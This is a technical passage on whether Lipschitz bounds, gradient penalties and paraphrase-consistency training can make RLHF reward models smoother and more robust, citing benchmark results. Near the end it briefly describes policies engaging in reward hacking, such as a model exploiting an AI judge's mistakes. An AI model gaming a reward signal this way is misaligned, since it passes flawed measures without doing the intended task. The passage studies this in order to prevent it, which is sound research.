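A Lipschitz bound can exclude some reward functions on texts, but it may be too loose to exclude any. If all rewards lie between −5 and 5, the rewards of two texts can differ by at most 10, so every such function satisfies a bound of 10 per word, and only a smaller bound restricts the reward. If rewards have no limits, a continuous function can violate every Lipschitz bound. For example, the square of the number of words rises by 201 when we add a word to a 100-word text, and by 2,001 when we add one to a 1,000-word text.

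### Networks are already continuous in their input vectors

A reward model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through many layers. The layers multiply the vectors by matrices, apply nonlinear functions, and average information across tokens. All these operations are continuous, so the score is a continuous function of the token vectors.

Most networks also rescale vectors by dividing them by their own size. This would cause a jump at the zero vector, but programmers normally prevent it by adding a small constant to the divisor. Some large models send each token to only a few of many sub-networks, so a tiny change in a vector can switch the sub-network and make the output jump.

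This continuity doesn't restrict the scores of actual texts. There are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so their vectors are isolated points. A continuous function can take any values at finitely many isolated points, as the straight-line construction showed for accuracy levels.

### Four ways to limit how fast a reward changes

Engineers have several methods for making a network less sensitive to its input, with very different guarantees.

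| Method | What the developer does | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Scales down any weight matrix that stretches vectors too much | A bound for all inputs, if every other part of the network has a known bound |
| Architecture with a built-in bound | Replaces the parts that have no bound | A bound for all inputs, which still depends on the size of the weights |
| Gradient penalty | Adds to the loss wherever the reward is too steep at a sampled input | No strict limit, and no check between the sampled inputs |
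| Paraphrase consistency | Adds to the loss when two wordings of a response get different scores | No strict limit, and no check on other wordings |

The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) describes the standard way to bound a network's stretch, which is to multiply the bounds of its successive layers. Three layers that each stretch vectors by at most 2 have a combined bound of 8.

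The network's true Lipschitz constant may be much lower than the product of its layers' spectral norms. Suppose one layer triples the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next halves the first and doubles the second. Their spectral norms are 3 and 2, which gives a bound of 6, but together they multiply the coordinates by 1.5 and 1, so the true constant is 1.5. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for networks without attention, so engineers usually accept a loose bound.

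Language models also add each layer's input to its output. If the layer has a bound of 1, the sum can have a bound of 2, and after 32 such layers the calculated bound exceeds 4 billion. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) use a weighted average instead. In a network with $N$ layers, they multiply each layer's input by $(N-1)/N$ and its output by $1/N$ before adding them, so the combined bound stays at 1 if every layer has a bound of 1.

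A gradient penalty is easier to add. *PreferenceFlow* (2026), a paper on robot control, uses

$$\big[\max\big(0,\ \|\nabla_a F(s,a)\| - g_{\max}\big)\big]^2,$$

where $F(s,a)$ is the score of action $a$ in situation $s$, $\|\nabla_a F\|$ is the slope of the score in its steepest direction, and $g_{\max}$ is the limit. With a limit of 10, a slope of 8 costs nothing and a slope of 12 adds 4 to the loss before weighting. But a reward can be flat at two neighbouring responses and steep between them, and a penalty computed only at those two responses would miss the steep part.

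### The Lipschitz constant of self-attention

Multiplying the layers' bounds works only if every layer has one. The difficult case is *self-attention*, which combines information from different tokens. It replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all tokens' vectors (after multiplying them by learned matrices). The weights depend on dot products between vectors, which are large when two vectors are long and point in similar directions.

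Kim and colleagues prove that standard self-attention has no Lipschitz bound if its input vectors can be arbitrarily large. For example, if three tokens have one number each, 0, $M$ and $-M$, and all the learned weights are 1, the first token gives equal weight to all three, so its output is 0. Raising its value slightly above 0 shifts the weight towards $M$, and the output rises $(1 + 2M^2)/3$ times as fast as the input. This factor is 67 for $M = 10$ and 6,667 for $M = 100$.

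A bound does exist if the vectors have limited size. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the rescaling step in most language models ensures this. They prove that the bound then grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. When they measured the local slope in two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, it grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ on ordinary text. At that rate, a text sixteen times as long would be about twice as sensitive, compared with four times at $\sqrt n$. They also constructed inputs for which the slope grew like $\sqrt n$, so a guarantee for all inputs can't rely on the slower growth.

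Kim and colleagues propose a form of attention whose weights depend on the distance between vectors instead of their dot product. If the network also uses the same matrix for both sides of the comparison, this attention has a Lipschitz bound that holds however large the vectors are. With Euclidean distance, the bound grows like $\sqrt n \log n$ and depends on the size of the learned matrices, so a developer still has to limit their size.

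### What a tight bound costs

Suppose two responses are 0.1 apart in the embedding, the space of vectors in which we measure distance, and 95% of people prefer the first. Bradley-Terry needs a reward gap of $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$, so the Lipschitz bound must be at least $2.94/0.1 = 29.4$. (This assumes the standard formula, since a bound means nothing without a fixed scale.)

With a bound of 10, the gap can't exceed 1, so the model predicts that at most 73% prefer the first response. The average loss on this pair rises from 0.199 to 0.363. More labels wouldn't reduce the loss, because the bound excludes the correct prediction.

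The bound can also change the relative importance of different improvements. If the responses in a second pair are 1 unit apart and 95% again prefer one of them, a bound of 10 allows this pair the full gap of 2.94. If we train a policy with the KL-regularised objective and $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the better response by 19 in the second pair but by only 2.7 in the first. Changing $\beta$ can't correct both pairs. The policy would learn too little from improvements that require only a small change, such as correcting one digit in the dose of a medicine.

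A bound can help when the data would otherwise push rewards to infinity, as they do with one label per pair. Under a bound of 10, the reward gap between two responses 0.1 apart cannot exceed 1. But if training reaches that limit, the gap depends only on the bound and the distance, and doesn't reflect how many people would agree with the label.

Tight bounds also make large networks less accurate. Newhouse and colleagues trained language models to predict the next token while enforcing a bound throughout training. A small model with 2 million parameters did well on Shakespeare's works with a bound below 2, reaching a validation accuracy of 60%. With 145 million parameters and ordinary internet text, the results were much worse:

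| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 39.4% |
| Tight constraint | 10 | 21.2% |
| Loose constraint | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |

The loosely constrained model also needed four times as much training text as the standard one. Its bound of $10^{264}$ is useless as a guarantee, but it may greatly overstate the model's real sensitivity. The model's largest activation on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model, so the constrained model was operating far from the worst case.

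A reward model outputs only one number, so it might work under a tighter bound than a model that predicts text. But developers usually build reward models from language models trained without such a bound, so they would have to impose it on an existing network or repeat the pretraining with the bound in place.

### Adding "not" and rewriting a sentence

So far we have assumed that we know how far apart two responses are. Adding "not" to "Cyril Ramaphosa is the president of South Africa" changes only one word but reverses the meaning. The paraphrase "The South African head of state is Ramaphosa" is several word edits away from the original sentence but means the same thing.

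No single limit on how much a one-word edit can change the reward handles both cases well. If 95% of people prefer the correct sentence to its negation, the limit must be at least 2.94. A longer answer and its paraphrase might be twenty edits apart, so this limit would allow their rewards to differ by 59 units, which is practically no restriction. Keeping their rewards within 0.1 units of each other would require a limit of 0.005, but then Bradley-Terry would predict that at most 50.1% of people prefer the correct sentence to its negation.

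Distances between a network's input vectors also have problems. Newhouse and colleagues compare vectors position by position and use the largest difference as the distance. Inserting "not" near the beginning of a sentence moves every later word by one position, so the original and the negated version can be as far apart as two unrelated sentences. A sentence and its paraphrase can also be that far apart.

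A distance based on meaning should work better. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that distance is hard to define for language models and suggest measuring it in the model's internal representation space. Near the end of a reward model, a single vector represents the whole response, and the score is usually a weighted sum of that vector's coordinates. The Lipschitz bound of this last step is the length (norm) of the weight vector, so keeping that length at or below 29.4 guarantees a bound of 29.4.

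Training normally changes the earlier layers too, which weakens that guarantee. If training moves two responses from 0.1 apart to 0.3 apart, the same bound allows their rewards to differ by 8.8 instead of 2.94. A developer can prevent this by freezing the earlier layers, but then the original language model determines which responses count as similar. If it places a sentence close to its negation, the reward model can't give them sufficiently different rewards, and if it gives both the same embedding, any reward computed from that embedding must be the same for both.

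The ideal distance between two responses would be the size of the reward gap between them, so that responses are far apart exactly when people strongly prefer one to the other. Anyone who already knew that distance would have little left to learn from comparisons. A developer who chooses a distance is therefore assuming something about what people care about, and that assumption can be refuted by comparisons only for pairs that people have judged.

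### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

Developers can use partial knowledge of what people care about without specifying a complete distance. They may know, for instance, that a typing error or a change of wording shouldn't reverse a preference.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models meet this condition. It alters pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, in 28 ways. Some changes add quotation marks or spaces around punctuation, and others introduce typos, paraphrase the text or rename variables in code. Most changes apply to both responses, so the better one should stay better.

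They tested ten leading reward models, and accuracy dropped substantially across all types and sizes. In the original mathematics problems, correct answers always appeared in a box and wrong answers under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Among the seven models that output scores directly, the one that was initially most accurate no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

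Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores. For a response with a human rating $s$, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2, \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

If the reward model gives a response rated 4 a score of 4 and its paraphrase a score of 3, the first term is zero and the second is 10. Because the data consisted of ratings, the method fitted numerical scores directly instead of using the Bradley-Terry formula. One could add the same penalty to a Bradley-Terry loss.

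The table shows how often each model preferred the better response.

| Test set | Original, standard training | Original, with penalty | Reworded, standard training | Reworded, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy between original and reworded texts on all four test sets, but it also lowered accuracy on the original texts. On safety, the model with the penalty was less accurate on the reworded texts too, so its smaller drop there is no improvement. Using the paraphrases only as extra training examples reduced the drop less, so the penalty has an effect beyond that of extra data.

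The improvement on difficult chat and reasoning did not come from paraphrases. The drop caused by paraphrasing fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points on difficult chat and rose from 4.9 to 5.5 points on reasoning, while the drops from other changes shrank. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a penalty of zero. The penalty may therefore reduce sensitivity in general instead of teaching the model which differences in wording to ignore.

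The researchers also used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses. The response chosen by the model with the penalty won up to 59% of the comparisons. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta language model that had also written the training paraphrases, so a test with human judges would be more convincing.

Later work tests similar weaknesses. Tests in *Reward Auditor* (2025) add unusual punctuation, emphasis and meaningless usernames after the user's instruction, and also change the style of responses. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses reWordBench to compare three training methods on models from Google and Alibaba.

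*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies reward models that estimate how much of a task a robot has completed. Changing the wording of the instruction changed their scores for the same behaviour. Averaging the scores over several wordings helped only partly and required several queries per estimate. Penalising variance across wordings during training substantially improved both consistency and accuracy, with no extra queries afterwards. The training data included the robot's true progress, and most judgments about the quality of a text have no equivalent measure.

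Paraphrases can also share the feature that misleads the reward model. If a model overrates responses with lists and every paraphrase keeps the list, all versions get the same inflated score. *DARC* (2026) therefore generates half its rewrites with ordinary changes of wording and aims the other half at known weaknesses of reward models. This mixture gave the best overall balance in its tests, but the developer has to suspect a weakness in advance to target it.

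### Has anyone tried a bounded reward model?

No published trial of RLHF for language models seems to enforce a Lipschitz bound on the reward model. Researchers have tried related methods, mostly in other fields or with weaker forms of smoothness.

*PreferenceFlow* comes closest to enforcing continuity. When a person takes over from a robot, the system records the person's action as better than the robot's and fits a Bradley-Terry model to such pairs. A gradient penalty discourages steep slopes in the learned reward, because the system uses the slope to correct the robot's actions. A second penalty pushes the slope towards zero near actions from expert demonstrations. Robot actions are lists of numbers that can change by small amounts, so they have a more natural distance than texts do. But even for robot actions, the penalty sets no strict bound on the slope.

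*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to score each step of a language model's solution to a mathematical problem. Training pulled each step's score towards the scores of later steps. The average change in score relative to the distance between consecutive steps fell from 0.333 to 0.274. Results improved by up to 6.6% when the reward model was used to select the best of many solutions, and by up to 23.7% when it was used to search through partial solutions.

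These results don't isolate the effect of smoothness, because the method also changes what each score predicts. An average of 0.274 also allows much steeper changes at individual steps. Some steep changes are desirable, since one false step can ruin a correct solution. Nikulkov recognises the same conflict in his penalty on score differences between neighbouring tokens. Most tokens are filler that shouldn't affect the score much, but smoothness may reduce accuracy for tokens that carry substantial information, such as the surname in an answer about South Africa's president. He leaves the developer to adjust the penalty's weight.

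*Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) measured the slopes of rewards without limiting them. It divided changes in reward by distances in the internal space of an image generator. The largest ratio was between 0.0018 and 0.0025 for every reward function it tested, and the averages were 8 to 14 times smaller. The paper concludes that such rewards are generally Lipschitz continuous in this space. However, a sample of pairs can only show that the true bound is at least as large as the steepest slope found. The ratios also depend on the units of reward and distance, so we can't compare them with the 29.4 in our example.

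Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and alter how the policy learns from it. They penalise policies for which a small change in parameters would strongly affect the expected reward. Their argument assumes that the true reward has a Lipschitz bound $L$. If the reward model assigns a gap larger than $K$ to two responses at most $\delta$ apart, and $K > L\delta$, at least part of that gap must be an error. They prove that the excess Bradley-Terry loss is at least

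$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P,$$

where $P$ is the probability of drawing such a pair from the policy. With a true bound of 10, a distance of 0.1 and learned gaps above 2.94 in 5% of pairs, the excess loss is at least 0.0048.

In one experiment, a small language model learned to solve school mathematics problems while another language model judged its answers. The policy's gradient grew when it began to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the penalty prevented this. In RLHF, the penalty also led to a higher win rate than a KL penalty, with a GPT model as the judge. This is encouraging evidence that steepness can indicate reward hacking. But the theory covers only policies that choose continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so the evidence for language models comes from the experiments.

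### A smooth reward can still be wrong

Many rewards may fit the data even under a Lipschitz bound, and the smoothest of them isn't necessarily the right one. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether their method avoids regions where the reward is flat but incorrect.

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) gives an example from a simulated grid in which experts move right towards a goal. Without enough constraint, the learned reward overfitted the exact paths in the demonstrations. A penalty based on spectral norms produced a simpler reward, but that reward did not increase from left to right, so it did not capture the experts' shared purpose. A different penalty, designed to keep only what the experts had in common, recovered the left-to-right increase.

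The choice of distance can also determine the result, as in the earlier example where the more accurate response was always the longer one. The comparisons require only that the weights on accuracy and length add up to 1. If annotators care only about accuracy, the true weights are 1 and 0. With ordinary straight-line distance, the true reward has a Lipschitz bound of 1, but the smoothest reward that fits has a bound of 0.71. Its weights are 0.5 and 0.5, so a developer who picked it would reward length as much as accuracy.

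If the distance measure counts a unit of length a tenth as much as a unit of accuracy, the smoothest fit gives length a weight of 0.01. That weight rises to 0.99 if a unit of length counts ten times as much. These rewards fit the comparisons equally well.
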